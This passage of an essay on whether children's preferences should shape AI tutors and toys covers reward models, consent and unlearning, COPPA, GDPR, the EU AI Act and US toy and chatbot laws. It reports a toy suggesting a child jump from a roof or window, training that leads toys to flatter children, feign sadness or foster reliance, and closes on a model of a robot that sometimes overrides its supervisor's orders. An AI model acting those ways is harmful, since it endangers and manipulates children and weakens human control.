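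### A nine-year-old who always rejects hard exercises

Suppose a maths tutor lets a nine-year-old choose between an easy exercise and a hard one forty times over several weeks, and she taps the easy one every time.

| Target | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| Her present choices | Stops offering hard exercises |
| Time spent | Sets whatever keeps her at the screen longest |
| Choices she never contradicts | Stops offering hard exercises, unless she misunderstood the choice |
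| Her informed preference | Sets hard exercises if she would want them on knowing what they lead to |
| Her improvement | Sets hard exercises if they do in fact improve her |
| Her self-government | Requires some, explains why, and lets her choose which and when |
| Her open future | Requires those that later mathematics depends on and drops the rest |
| An agreed standard of good tutoring | Sets work at the difficulty that the standard prescribes |

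The tutor is most confident when it follows the girl's present choices. Under the choice formula that developers use for reward models, no finite gap in score makes a refusal certain, so fitting the model to her forty refusals of hard exercises out of forty would keep widening the gap until some other part of the training stopped it. Bernheim and Rangel's rule has a similar consequence, because it would leave the question open if she occasionally took the hard exercise but treats forty refusals out of forty as decisive evidence against hard exercises. Adults who want to overrule her must first show that the forty choices are suspect.

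They could start by asking what she thinks happens when she gets an exercise wrong. If she wrongly believes that mistakes lower her school report, the tutor can correct her and offer the choice again. If she then picks some hard exercises, her earlier refusals were mistakes in Bernheim and Rangel's sense. If she keeps refusing, she probably does dislike them, though that does not show whether they are good for her.

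Even with targets set by adults, a teacher committed to the girl's improvement would need her help to find out why she refuses the "hard" exercises. She may refuse because she cannot read the word problems, or because every offer came at six o'clock, when she was hungry. She may even find the exercises tedious, if they are long sums that she mastered a year ago. The teacher would respond differently to each reason.

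### Which adults, and whose idea of good?

Even if adults should set the objective, they may disagree about what it should be. The girl's mother wants her to get into a selective school, and her father wants her to stop crying over homework. Her teacher wants the class to stay on the same chapter. The education ministry is focused on a national test, and the company needs the family to renew its subscription. Millum observes that people's views on raising children often reflect their deepest beliefs about what makes a life go well, so more data about her fractions will not resolve the disagreement. If she were 15, she would probably disagree with her parents too.

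Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiation, which is fairer than leaving the matter to the company. A nine-year-old cannot negotiate on equal terms, but one of their suggestions would give her more weight: when people disagree about what is harmful, developers might give priority to those the harm would affect most.

In practice, the company that makes an AI tutor writes its objective. Parents have authority over a child partly because they look after her and have to answer for how she turns out. The company does not gain that authority when her school buys a licence. It needs permission from adults who do have it, and those adults need some way to check what the tutor is optimising.

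Adults can also mistake their own tastes for the child's good. Mill complained that most opinions about how others should behave are mere likings, and that widespread agreement makes such an opinion only "many people's liking instead of one". His remedy was to let each person run her own life, but he did not extend it to children. A ministry might decide that good pupils are tidy and cheerful, and an AI tutor could then press a million children to be tidy and cheerful. Teachers have always had such ideals too, but their ideals have differed, and a child usually gets a new teacher every year. Feinberg's view offers some protection, since it forbids adults to close off ways of life merely because they dislike them.

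Another objection is that this planning treats childhood as preparation for adulthood. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Samantha Brennan argue that childhood has goods of its own, such as free play, which are worth having whether or not they produce a better adult. Conrad (2025), in *A plea for a child-orientated ethics of childhood*, likewise questions the standard liberal distinction between children and adults, which is based on autonomy. If there are such goods, a tutor that scores every afternoon by its effect on later exams could make a child's life worse even if it taught her a great deal.

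Brennan has criticised Schapiro for describing childhood as a predicament. *Saplings or Caterpillars* replies that Brennan seems to read this as a claim about how well children's lives go, when philosophers may also be asking about their status or importance. It may be true both that children's lives are better than adults' from the inside and that adults should help them grow up. This removes the apparent contradiction, but it does little to help a designer decide how an AI system should divide a child's free hour between practising fractions and building a den in the garden.

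Supporters of adult control can and should include play in the objective. The tutor is then meant to protect the girl's enjoyment as well, which gives adults another reason to consult her.

### Using feedback as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the preferences developers collect as information about what matters to people. This leaves open what the system should aim for. Adults could treat a child's reactions the same way.

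Suppose the girl's parents and teacher agree that her exercises should stretch her without overwhelming her. The designers think there is a 20% chance that her current exercises are too hard. They know that children like her give up partway through 60% of sessions when the exercises are too hard, and 10% when they are not. If she gives up today, the chance that the exercises are too hard rises to 60% ((0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6), and the tutor should probably make them easier. If she would have given up anyway because dinner was ready, the chance stays at 20% and the tutor should continue with the same exercises.

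A tutor trained only to reduce the number of abandoned sessions would have reason to make the work easier in both cases. It would also have reason to show a dancing cat if that kept children in their seats however hard the work was. But designers who were using abandoned sessions to find out whether the work was too hard could then no longer rely on them.

This approach takes more effort than counting taps. Someone has to find those percentages by comparing children's reactions with other evidence, such as a later test or a conversation. Adults who interpret the reactions can also explain any of them away, taking tears as a sign that the work is challenging and silence as a sign that it is going well. They can guard against this by deciding beforehand which reactions would make them change the exercises. They could also tell the girl what they decided, since Schapiro thinks adults should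 justify the limits they set by principles, as far as possible, and not simply by their say-so. A nine-year-old can understand a rule like "If you get stuck three times, you can switch to an easier one," and she will notice if the tutor breaks it.

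## The view that children's reactions should be kept out of training, and what the law requires

An AI tutor can count how many times a girl gets stuck, and let her switch to an easier exercise after the third, without sending the count to its maker, keeping it after she logs off, or using it to change how it teaches other children. People who want children's reactions kept out of training object to those three further steps. Few of them mind a toy robot backing away when a six-year-old presses the red button, but they don't want the company to collect a million presses and fit a reward model to them. Some would ban only training models shared between users, while others would also ban personalisation that depends on a lasting record of the child.

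### Consent, and taking it back

Companies usually justify using someone's data by saying that the person agreed. That agreement means little unless the company explains what it will do and the person understands and is free to refuse. A nine-year-old can understand that a button makes a robot stay farther away. Training a shared system is much harder to explain to her, because it changes the replies that strangers will get later. She also may not feel free to refuse if it means losing a toy that her friends have.

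Adults' understanding is not much better. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website she visited would take an American about 200 hours a year. If poor understanding ruled out training on children's data, it would seem to rule out training on most adults' data as well. Supporters of exclusion can reply that the law holds adults to contracts they did not read, but in America and England it lets minors back out of most contracts. A company that uses a child's data would therefore need to be able to undo that use if she changes her mind.

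Parents can consent on a child's behalf, but they normally do so for the child's benefit. A father can reasonably let a company's AI tutor analyse his daughter's spelling mistakes so that she learns to spell. If the company also uses her mistakes to improve the product for other families, she may gain nothing. Medical researchers face a similar problem, and usually ask for the child's agreement as well as the parent's.

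A developer can easily delete a child's records, but removing their effect on a trained system can be very difficult. In the earlier example of a reward model, children picked a tutor's short explanation over its long one in 73 of 100 comparisons, which put the short one's score about one point higher. Suppose one girl made ten of those 73 picks and her father withdraws consent. The developer can refit the reward model in seconds to the other 90 comparisons, 63 of which favour the short explanation, and the gap falls to 0.85 points. But the developer has already trained the tutor using the old reward model's scores, which helped to set millions of the tutor's internal numbers, and nobody can simply subtract the girl's share from them. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the tutor from the version that existed before this training.

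Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. If there are twenty parts and all of a child's data is in one, the developer has to retrain only one model when she withdraws. However, each model learns from less data, and the developer must plan for withdrawals before training starts. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from the child, but it is hard to prove that none of the child's influence remains.

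Privacy rules complicate the withdrawal of a child's data. To retrain without one girl's picks, the developer must still have everyone else's and know which ones were hers. A careful company might delete all its records after a year, and it could then no longer retrain this way. A company will therefore struggle to promise both prompt deletion and complete withdrawal unless it leaves children's data out from the start.

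How much this matters depends on the data. Ten taps among ten million have almost no effect on a model and reveal very little about the child who made them. Training on conversations is riskier. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that people could get the language model GPT-2 to reproduce names and phone numbers from its training text. Companies often store a rating together with the conversation it refers to, so keeping a child's rating may also mean keeping a good deal of private material.

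### More recording, and unpaid help

A company that learns from children's reactions has a reason to record more of them, and those recordings can leak. A toy controlled only by a button needs no camera, but adding one becomes worthwhile if the designers find that frowns predict which jokes fail. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a press release from the sponsor of New York's toy ban, warns that chatbot toys pick up background conversations and family discussions as well as play, and that some models share data with outside firms for analytics and advertising. It also reports that in February two US senators found a public website where visitors could download thousands of pieces of data about specific children's interactions with a toy robot called Miko.

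Shared training, though, needs far fewer children than companies tend to record. Suppose 73% of all children prefer the short explanation. If a company asked 1,000 children chosen at random, its estimate would usually be within three percentage points of 73%. Asking a million would reduce the error to less than a tenth of a point, which is more precision than designers need. The company could recruit 1,000 families, explain the study properly, pay them, and stop recording everyone else. It would need more data to learn about unusual situations, such as how to help a child who stammers.

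Personalisation requires data about each child, but the company may not need to see it. A toy robot can work out from video how close a girl likes it to come, store that distance, and delete the video. People who object to all lasting records would still object to this, but their position is harder to defend when the record stays in the girl's own toy, which is about the least surprising place to keep it.

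Another objection is about pay. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), the economist Glen Weyl and several co-authors argued that people who supply data to technology companies are doing valuable work and should be paid. This argument is harder to apply to children, because most societies restrict children's work and protect their earnings. California has had special rules on child actors' earnings since 1939, and Illinois extended similar protection in 2024 to children who appear in their families' money-making videos.

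Tapping a thumbs-up is much less work for a child than acting in a film. It takes a second and may get her a better toy. If companies paid for each rating, children would have a reason to rate more often and less carefully, and poorer families would be under the most pressure to let them. Each child would probably earn very little anyway. The lack of payment is a good reason for schools and parents to ask for something in return, such as a cheaper licence for a tutor that their pupils helped to correct, but it is weak support for excluding children altogether.

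### What child-advocacy groups ask for

Child-advocacy groups have campaigned especially hard against AI toys. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports that more than 155 advocates and experts asked Amazon and eBay in November to stop selling the toys. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, urged parents to buy traditional toys for the holidays without waiting for New York's ban to take effect.

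Children Now sponsored California's AI toy ban. The group's president, Ted Lempert, says in the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that AI toys without guardrails could do "serious damage to our youngest kids" and that the bill gives the state time to set safety standards. Children Now's fact sheet, *SB 867* (2026), begins with the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming a romantic and emotional relationship with a chatbot. His mother sued the chatbot's maker, and they agreed to settle in January 2026.

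These statements are about what toys and chatbots tell children and how attached children become to them. They do not rule out a safe toy that learns from its owner, and Lempert's wish for standards suggests that some AI toys could eventually go on sale. The worry about attachment is relevant to training because a toy that learns from how long children play with it could learn to be hard to put down.

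Toys can also be dangerous without learning anything from children. The New York press release describes a tester who told Miko that she liked jumping off her bunk and asked where else she could jump from. The toy suggested a tree, a bench, her roof or a window, and told her to be safe. Keeping children's reactions out of training would not have prevented this. A complaint from a child or parent might have helped the maker find the fault, if an employee had read it and decided what to change.

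### Systems fitted to adults

If developers leave children out, their systems will learn from adults. For InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare replies. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, nearly three-quarters were between 18 and 34, and none was under 18. A reward model trained on such people's choices learns to favor replies that young adults find clear, which a nine-year-old may not understand.

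Speech recognition has a similar problem. Children have higher voices than adults and pronounce words less predictably, so software trained on adults tends to mishear them. A family might reasonably prefer a toy that keeps no recordings, but the child then has to repeat herself. Reason Foundation's testimony against California's toy ban, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), argues that the ban would deny children potentially beneficial technology. Excluding children's data from training has a similar but milder drawback, because children keep the technology but it suits them less well.

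Developers can make up for some of this without using children's reactions. They could ask primary-school teachers to compare explanations, since teachers know what usually confuses nine-year-olds and can tell whether the working is correct. Teachers are probably less reliable judges of what nine-year-olds find funny. A developer could check this by comparing teachers' choices with those of children who had agreed to take part in a small study. If the two groups made the same choice 90% of the time on clarity but only 55% on jokes, the developer could rely on teachers to judge clarity but would need children to judge jokes.

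Another substitute is carefully chosen text. Mir Tafseer Nayeem and Davood Rafiei (2024), in *KidLM*, collected and checked writing for children, some of it by children, and trained a language model on it. Such models learn by guessing hidden words, which are usually chosen at random. Nayeem and Rafiei made some kinds of word more likely to be hidden than others, so that the model concentrated on vocabulary and ideas suited to children. In their tests, it did well at understanding text for lower school grades, avoided stereotypes, and captured some of children's own preferences.

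Those results are encouraging for anyone who wants to train AI systems without watching children, though KidLM fills in missing words and does not hold conversations. Adults also choose most of what gets published for children, so the text partly reflects what editors and parents like. Training on that text can teach a tutor to write "shrink" instead of "diminish", but it cannot show whether an explanation of fractions helped a particular girl or how much weight the tutor should give her enjoyment.

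Keeping children's data out also requires identifying which users are children. Asking everyone for identification would mean collecting more personal data in order to protect privacy. Software can avoid this by guessing users' ages from their behaviour, and its mistakes do less harm here than when a company decides whom to let in. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 ratings come from children, and the software flags 90% of the children's ratings and, by mistake, 10% of the adults'. If the company drops all the flagged ratings, it keeps 860, of which only five come from children. It also loses 95 adults' ratings, but it can easily replace them.

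### What COPPA requires

The main US federal law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, writes the detailed rule that implements it. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) sets out the latest amendments and the reasons for them. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

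The rule covers online services directed to children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. An operator must tell the parent what it collects and why, and get verifiable parental consent before collecting, using or disclosing the information. To get consent, it can, for example, use a card payment system that notifies the account holder, or ask multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not reasonably answer. Parents can later see what kinds of information the operator holds, have it deleted and stop further collection.

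Most reactions that interest designers count as personal information. Video of a child frowning at a hint counts because it shows the child. A thumbs-up counts if the operator collects it from a child online and links it to an identifier such as the child's account. The amended rule adds biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone, such as voiceprints, faceprints and gait patterns. The FTC had proposed covering all data derived from a child's voice, face or gait, but dropped that wording. A count of button presses that never leaves the toy is outside the rule because nobody has collected it online.

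As an exception, a company can use a recording of a child's voice to answer a spoken request without parental consent, provided that it collects no other personal information and deletes the recording immediately afterwards. Data Protection Report (2025), a law-firm blog, notes that the company must also describe this practice in its online notice. A toy can therefore respond to a child saying "stop" without a parent's consent, but the company needs that consent to keep the recording to improve its speech recognition.

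Under the amended rule, companies may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which they collected it, and never indefinitely. Each company must publish a policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data, and a timeframe for deleting it.

The FTC considered going further on engagement by barring companies from prompting children to use a service on the basis of information collected under certain exceptions to parental consent. Commenters objected that this could also block homework reminders, and the agency agreed that its wording was too broad. It also asked whether to distinguish personalisation that users choose from personalisation that companies devise. A group of state attorneys general wanted one of the exceptions to cover only tools that let users set up a service for themselves, and to exclude personalisation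 based on what they search for, buy and watch. The FTC did not write this distinction into the rule.

### When a company trains its own model

In its commentary, the FTC explained that a company needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's information to a third party unless the disclosure is integral to the service. It said that disclosing data to third parties to train or develop AI is not integral. Data Protection Report describes the commentary as including "a consent requirement for use in AI training", which is broader than the FTC's statement about disclosure to third parties.

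If a toy maker sends children's recordings to an outside AI laboratory to train the laboratory's model, the parent must be able to refuse this while agreeing to the toy's other uses of the data. If the laboratory makes the toy itself and trains its own model on the recordings, the separate-consent requirement does not apply because the laboratory has disclosed nothing to a third party, even though the child's data may end up in the same model.

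A company that trains its own model must still follow the rest of the rule, including getting the parent's general consent and listing the purpose in its notice. In discussing data retention, the FTC accepts that a company may collect children's information to improve its service if it discloses that purpose, the business need, and a time for deletion. The passage does not mention AI, but training a model is a fairly natural example of improving a service.

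| What a company does with an under-13's personal information | What COPPA appears to require |
|---|---|
| Answers a spoken request and deletes the recording at once | No parental consent, but a description in the notice |
| Keeps reactions to personalise the child's toy | Parental consent, a stated purpose and a deletion time |
| Trains its own model for all users | The same general consent, with training covered by the stated purpose |
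| Gives the data to another company to train that company's model | A separate consent to the disclosure |

A company could therefore ask parents to accept in-house training as a condition of using the product. One provision may limit this by barring a company from making a child's participation depend on her giving more personal information than is reasonably necessary for the activity. A camera that serves only to collect frowns for training would be hard to defend. But a company may say that its toy needs the child's voice to work, and that training merely reuses data it already has. The rule does not clearly settle whether this is acceptable.

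Data Protection Report identifies other gaps. The FTC did not explain whether companies need consent to train on data they collected before the amendments took effect, what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training, or how the duty to dispose of data applies to training data. The second gap affects the father in the reward-model example. He can make the company delete his daughter's ten picks, but the rule does not specify what the company must do about the tutor.

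Existing FTC guidance lets schools consent in place of parents when a company collects pupils' data for educational purposes and no other commercial purpose. A company would find it hard to justify training a product for general sale under that permission. The FTC had proposed new rules for educational technology but postponed them, partly to avoid a conflict with changes that the Department of Education was planning.

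COPPA does not protect teenagers, and it gives companies with a general audience little reason to find out whether younger children use their products. Many children under 13 use chatbots despite the usual minimum age, but COPPA does not cover their data if the service is not aimed at children and the operator does not know they are under 13.

### Orders to delete data and models

The FTC has sometimes made companies destroy algorithms and models they built from children's data. In 2022 it and the Justice Department brought a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The government alleged that the sign-up process encouraged children under 13 to say they were older, and that the companies collected their data without proper parental consent. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete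 the illegally collected data, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. A 2023 order required Edmodo, an online learning platform, to delete models developed from children's data it had collected without permission from parents or schools.

The Alexa case, also from 2023, is closer to preference learning. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had failed to honour some parents' deletion requests. According to the complaint, children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', so the recordings gave Amazon valuable material for training Alexa to understand children. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and barred it from using such data to train its algorithms. The order did not require Amazon to destroy Alexa's existing models.

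Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that a company's wish to improve its algorithms did not override a legal ban on keeping data indefinitely. Better algorithms may well have helped children by making the voice assistant understand them better. Amazon could have improved its algorithms with recordings that parents had agreed to share and that it deleted on schedule.

All three cases were about companies that allegedly broke the law when they collected or kept the data. They show that regulators can order a company to destroy a model, which makes careless collection risky, but not that a company must retrain a model whenever a parent withdraws valid consent.

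### Rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the personal data of people of all ages and requires a company to have a legal basis for each use. If the company relies on consent for an online service offered directly to children, a parent must give or authorise that consent for a child under 16, though each country may lower the age to as little as 13. People can withdraw consent at any time, but this does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. They also have a right to erasure, which expressly covers data that online services collected from them as children.

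A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", which do not require consent. It must then weigh them against the person's interests, and the regulation calls for particular care if that person is a child. The test is flexible, so keeping children's conversations to correct a dangerous error in a toy would be easier to justify than keeping them to make the toy more absorbing.

Europe's data protection regulators have gone somewhat further than the FTC on what happens after training. In a December 2024 opinion, their joint board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and so may itself fall under the GDPR. It added that if a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator might order the company to erase the training data or even the model. A court or regulator would still have to decide what happens to a model that a company trained lawfully before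 a child changed her mind.

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and children there can consent to online services' use of their data from age 13. Since September 2021, its data regulator has applied the Children's Code to online services that under-18s are likely to use, including connected toys. Under the code, companies should put the child's best interests first, turn profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and avoid design tricks that push children into giving away data. They should collect only the data they need for the parts of a service that the child is actively and knowingly using, and give the child separate choices about the rest. A child doing a spelling exercise is not knowingly giving feedback through her facial expressions, so a company that wants to learn from them should at least ask her separately.

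The EU's AI Act regulates what systems do as well as what data they use. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in a way that materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended that effect. This matters for preference learning because trial-and-error training might lead a companion toy to say it is sad, simply because children then play longer. But regulators would have to show that significant harm was likely, and an extra twenty minutes of play would probably not be enough.

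The same act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A reading tutor that infers a child's emotions from frowns would be illegal in a European classroom. The ban may not apply when the child uses the same tutor at home, even for the same exercise.

### Toy bans and chatbot laws in US states

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a ban on chatbot toys on 24 November 2026 (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). The law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Legislature, 2026), prohibits anyone from making, distributing or selling a children's toy containing an AI companion. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that the toy injured anyone. The ban takes effect on 22 February 2027, 90 days after it became law, and expires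 five years later.

Many toys can still be sold under the act's definitions. The act takes its definition of "children's toy" from a federal law that covers toys for children aged 12 or younger. It takes "AI companion" from an existing New York law, which, as enacted in 2025, describes a system that simulates a continuing human-like relationship, partly by remembering what users have told it and what they prefer. A robot that learned only how close to come would not fit that description. In June the sponsor's office announced that a task force of four state bodies would study the risks during the pause, but the act does not create one.

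California had already passed a similar law. GovBuddy's copy of the official text, *SB 867* (2026), shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 10 September. The law bans toys for children under 16 that contain companion chatbots, and lasts until 1 January 2031. It exempts video game chatbots that can discuss only the game, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir users' emotions. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026) reports that members of Congress have introduced a federal bill on AI toys and that a Maryland bill to regulate them failed.

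Neither state's toy ban mentions training or requires companies to delete what toys already in homes have recorded. The bans keep some children's reactions out of training only because they keep the toys from reaching shops. Other laws matter more for chatbots on phones and computers.

California came close to regulating training directly. A 2025 bill would have limited the use of children's personal information to train the AI products it covered, according to *AB 1064*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The bill's author then worked with two other legislators on Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death in 2025.

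GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text of Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on the same day as the toy ban. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots may use or share personal information that a chatbot gathers from anyone under 18 only as necessary to provide or maintain a product or service the child requested, protect users' safety or the service's security and integrity, or meet legal obligations. The law does not mention training. A company could argue that it must train its models to "maintain" the service. That argument seems weak when the training is for a future product the child never requested, but the law probably allows an employee to read a child's complaint in order to fix a dangerous answer.

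The law also requires a chatbot's memory of past conversations to be off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. An exception covers information needed to carry out a user's preferences, such as educational settings. A tutoring chatbot could therefore remember that a girl asked it to wait before giving hints, but by default it could not use their old conversations to work out what keeps her talking. Operators may store conversations so that users aged 16 or over can continue them later, as long as they do not use them to build lasting profiles.

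Other provisions limit the training objective. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or discouraging them from taking breaks. A reward model fitted to children's ratings might favour all three behaviours, but operators must still take these measures even if children rate the behaviours highly.

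Adam's Law involves children in design by requiring operators that admit them to test, by January 2028 and every two years after that, whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Operators that do not determine a user's age must apply most of the protections to everyone. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Families can sue over some kinds of harm, but the law's provision for such suits does not cover the limits on data use.

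New York has addressed the same problem mainly by regulating what chatbots do. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that a bill on minors' use of chatbots passed the state Assembly unanimously in June despite opposition from technology and business groups. Bot Mutiny reports that Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October. The law bars twelve categories of unsafe features for minors and for users whose age the operator has not checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these features include flattery and outputs that imply the chatbot has a relationship with the user. As introduced, the bill also targeted storing and using data from earlier sessions about a user's mental or physical wellbeing, according to the New York State Senate.

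For teenagers' data, an older New York law may matter more. The Child Data Protection Act prohibits websites from collecting minors' personal data without consent, according to the governor's announcement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2024). The act lets companies use such data without consent for some internal operations, but these exclude research and development. A company would therefore probably need a 15-year-old's informed consent to train a new model on their conversations, even if it never shared them. COPPA has no equivalent requirement for that age group.

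### What chatbot companies tell users

Chatbot companies set their own policies within these laws and often revise those policies. By the end of 2025, four of the largest companies had taken rather different positions.

| Company | Stated position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Admitted users from age 13 and could train on their conversations, unless the user or a parent with a linked account turned this off |
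| Anthropic | Restricted Claude to adults, and asked them to choose whether it could train on their conversations |
| Google | Let under-13s use Gemini through accounts managed by parents, and said it would not train on their data |
| Meta | Said it did not train on public data from under-18s' accounts in the EU |

Of these policies, Google's for younger children comes closest to full exclusion. Anthropic's keeps minors' data out of training only if it keeps minors from using Claude, and a 14-year-old can claim to be 18. OpenAI left the decision about teenagers to families, who could make it only if they knew the setting existed.

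Two of these companies had special rules for ratings. If a user rated a reply, Anthropic could keep the conversation for up to five years and use it for training. OpenAI told users that rating a reply allowed it to train on the entire conversation, even if they had turned off training. A 15-year-old who gave a thumbs-up to a soothing answer the night before a chemistry test could have made everything else he typed in that conversation available for training.

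## The view that a child's say should depend on age and subject

Supporters of a graded approach would give a child more say in an AI system's objective as her understanding grows, in line with the "evolving capacities" principle in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They would also vary her say by subject. COPPA, by contrast, stops protecting children when they turn 13, regardless of what they understand or how a company wants to use their data. Doctors and medical researchers have used versions of the graded approach for decades.

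### How English law decides whether a child can decide

In 1980 Britain's health department told doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Victoria Gillick, who had daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare this guidance unlawful. The Court of Appeal sided with her and favoured a fixed age limit of 16. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overturned that decision in *Gillick v. West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and Anr* (1985).

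Lord Scarman, one of the judges, reasoned that parents have rights over a child so that they can protect her, and that these rights last only as long as she needs protecting. They give way once she has enough "understanding and intelligence" to make up her own mind on the matter in question. Lawyers call such a child "Gillick competent". For contraception, Scarman expected the girl to understand the moral and family questions, the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion, and the health risks of having sex at her age, as well as the medical advice. He thought her doctor should first try to persuade her to involve her parents.

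This test applies to one decision at a time. On the government's behalf, Lord Hunt told Parliament that a child under 16 may be able to consent to some treatments but not others, because some take more understanding (Hansard, 2002). By the same reasoning, a nine-year-old might be competent to decide how close a toy robot comes to her, but not whether its maker may train a model on her conversations.

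Scarman rejected a fixed age because growing up is a continuous process and any single line would treat some children unjustly. He admitted that his test, now called Gillick competence, made the law less certain and left a great deal to doctors, but he was willing to trust them because they had long training, a strict ethical code and severe penalties for abusing the power. Toy companies are not subject to comparable professional controls. Child Protection Resource's *How do children 'consent'?* reports that in 2025 the English Court of Appeal agreed that the test is limited to medical treatment, so for AI it is a useful analogy but not a rule that a court would apply.

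### Why a refusal can count for more than a yes

In English medical law, a competent child's refusal of treatment has less force than her consent. Her parents cannot override it by consenting on her behalf, according to Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Medical Treatment*, but a court can. 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) describes two young Jehovah's Witnesses who were competent to refuse blood, but judges declared that doctors could lawfully give it to them during an operation if necessary to prevent serious injury or death. Most refusals never reach a court. Wheeler's *Children refusing treatment* (2019) points out that competent minors turn down medicines and ignore physiotherapists "countless times every day", and doctors and parents work out what to do each time.

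A child's refusal counts for much more in medical research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) defines a child's assent as her "affirmative agreement", so failing to object does not count. A review board judges whether the children in a study are capable of assenting, based on their age, maturity and psychological state. HHS, the US health department, says that a capable child's refusal normally prevails even when her parents have agreed. Researchers usually need her parents' permission as well as her assent. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) likewise tells doctors to respect the dissent of people who cannot give full consent.

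The difference makes sense because treatment is for the child's own benefit, while research is largely for other people's. A boy may die if he refuses a blood transfusion, but he loses very little by refusing to join a study of children's responses to music. US review boards may let a study proceed without a child's assent if it offers an important benefit to her health that she could not get elsewhere.

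Using a child's feedback to train a shared AI system resembles research when it comes to consent, so the child's refusal should be final, and her agreement should not be enough without a parent's. An AI tutor that assigns her fractions is more like a doctor offering treatment, so adults may sometimes overrule the child.

Two other research practices would transfer easily to AI products. HHS suggests telling young children what taking part will be like, such as how long it will take and whether it will hurt. The maker of a toy robot could similarly tell a six-year-old that the robot will remember where she likes it to stand. HHS also expects researchers, in most cases, to seek fresh consent when a child in a continuing study reaches the legal age to give it. A company could ask its users at 18 whether it may keep what it learned about them at nine.

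### When reasoning and self-control mature

Scarman's test is mainly about understanding, but a teenager who understands a choice may still make it badly late at night. In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) measured reasoning and self-control separately in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas.

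The researchers measured the abilities that support reasoning with memory tests, including one in which people repeated digits backwards, and by counting how many words each person could produce in a minute. Their measure of self-control combined a questionnaire about resisting friends' influence with three tasks that tested whether people would wait for a larger reward, learn to avoid losing decks of cards, and pause to plan before starting a puzzle.

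Reasoning improved steeply from age 10 to about 16 and changed little afterwards. Self-control rose more gradually and reached adult levels only after 18. Icenogle and colleagues therefore propose two legal boundaries. One, perhaps at 16, would cover decisions people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The other, at 18 or later, would cover decisions in which those factors are likely to impair their judgement.

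The results varied more across countries than the two ages suggest. Reasoning followed an unexpected pattern in Jordan, and self-control showed no significant age trend in Jordan or Kenya. In Colombia, self-control peaked in the mid-20s and then declined. Across the whole sample, age accounted for only 9% of the variation in self-control, so it is a poor guide to how well a particular teenager resists temptation. The study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, and it recruited only in cities. It included nobody under 10, so a toy maker could not use it to determine when a child is old enough to make decisions.

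The difference between calm and pressured decisions is probably more useful to designers than an age cutoff. A 16-year-old can reason almost as well as an adult when he sits down on a Sunday to tell his AI tutor what he wants from it, but not when he taps "one more" at midnight with friends watching. A designer could give the Sunday settings more weight than the midnight taps and keep the same weighting after he turns 18, since adults would benefit from it too.

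### A robot that sometimes disobeys

Milli and colleagues, who think a self-driving car should ignore a child who switches it to manual by accident, model the problem mathematically as a person supervising a robot. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both aim for whatever is best by the person's values, which the person knows and the robot has to learn from the orders. The person's orders follow the choice formula with noise β, so some of them are mistakes.

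The robot scores an action by its features, such as speed or distance, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. It begins with a range of guesses about the weights. After each order, it raises the probability of the guesses that made that order likely and lowers the probability of the others. It then takes the action with the best average score across its guesses.

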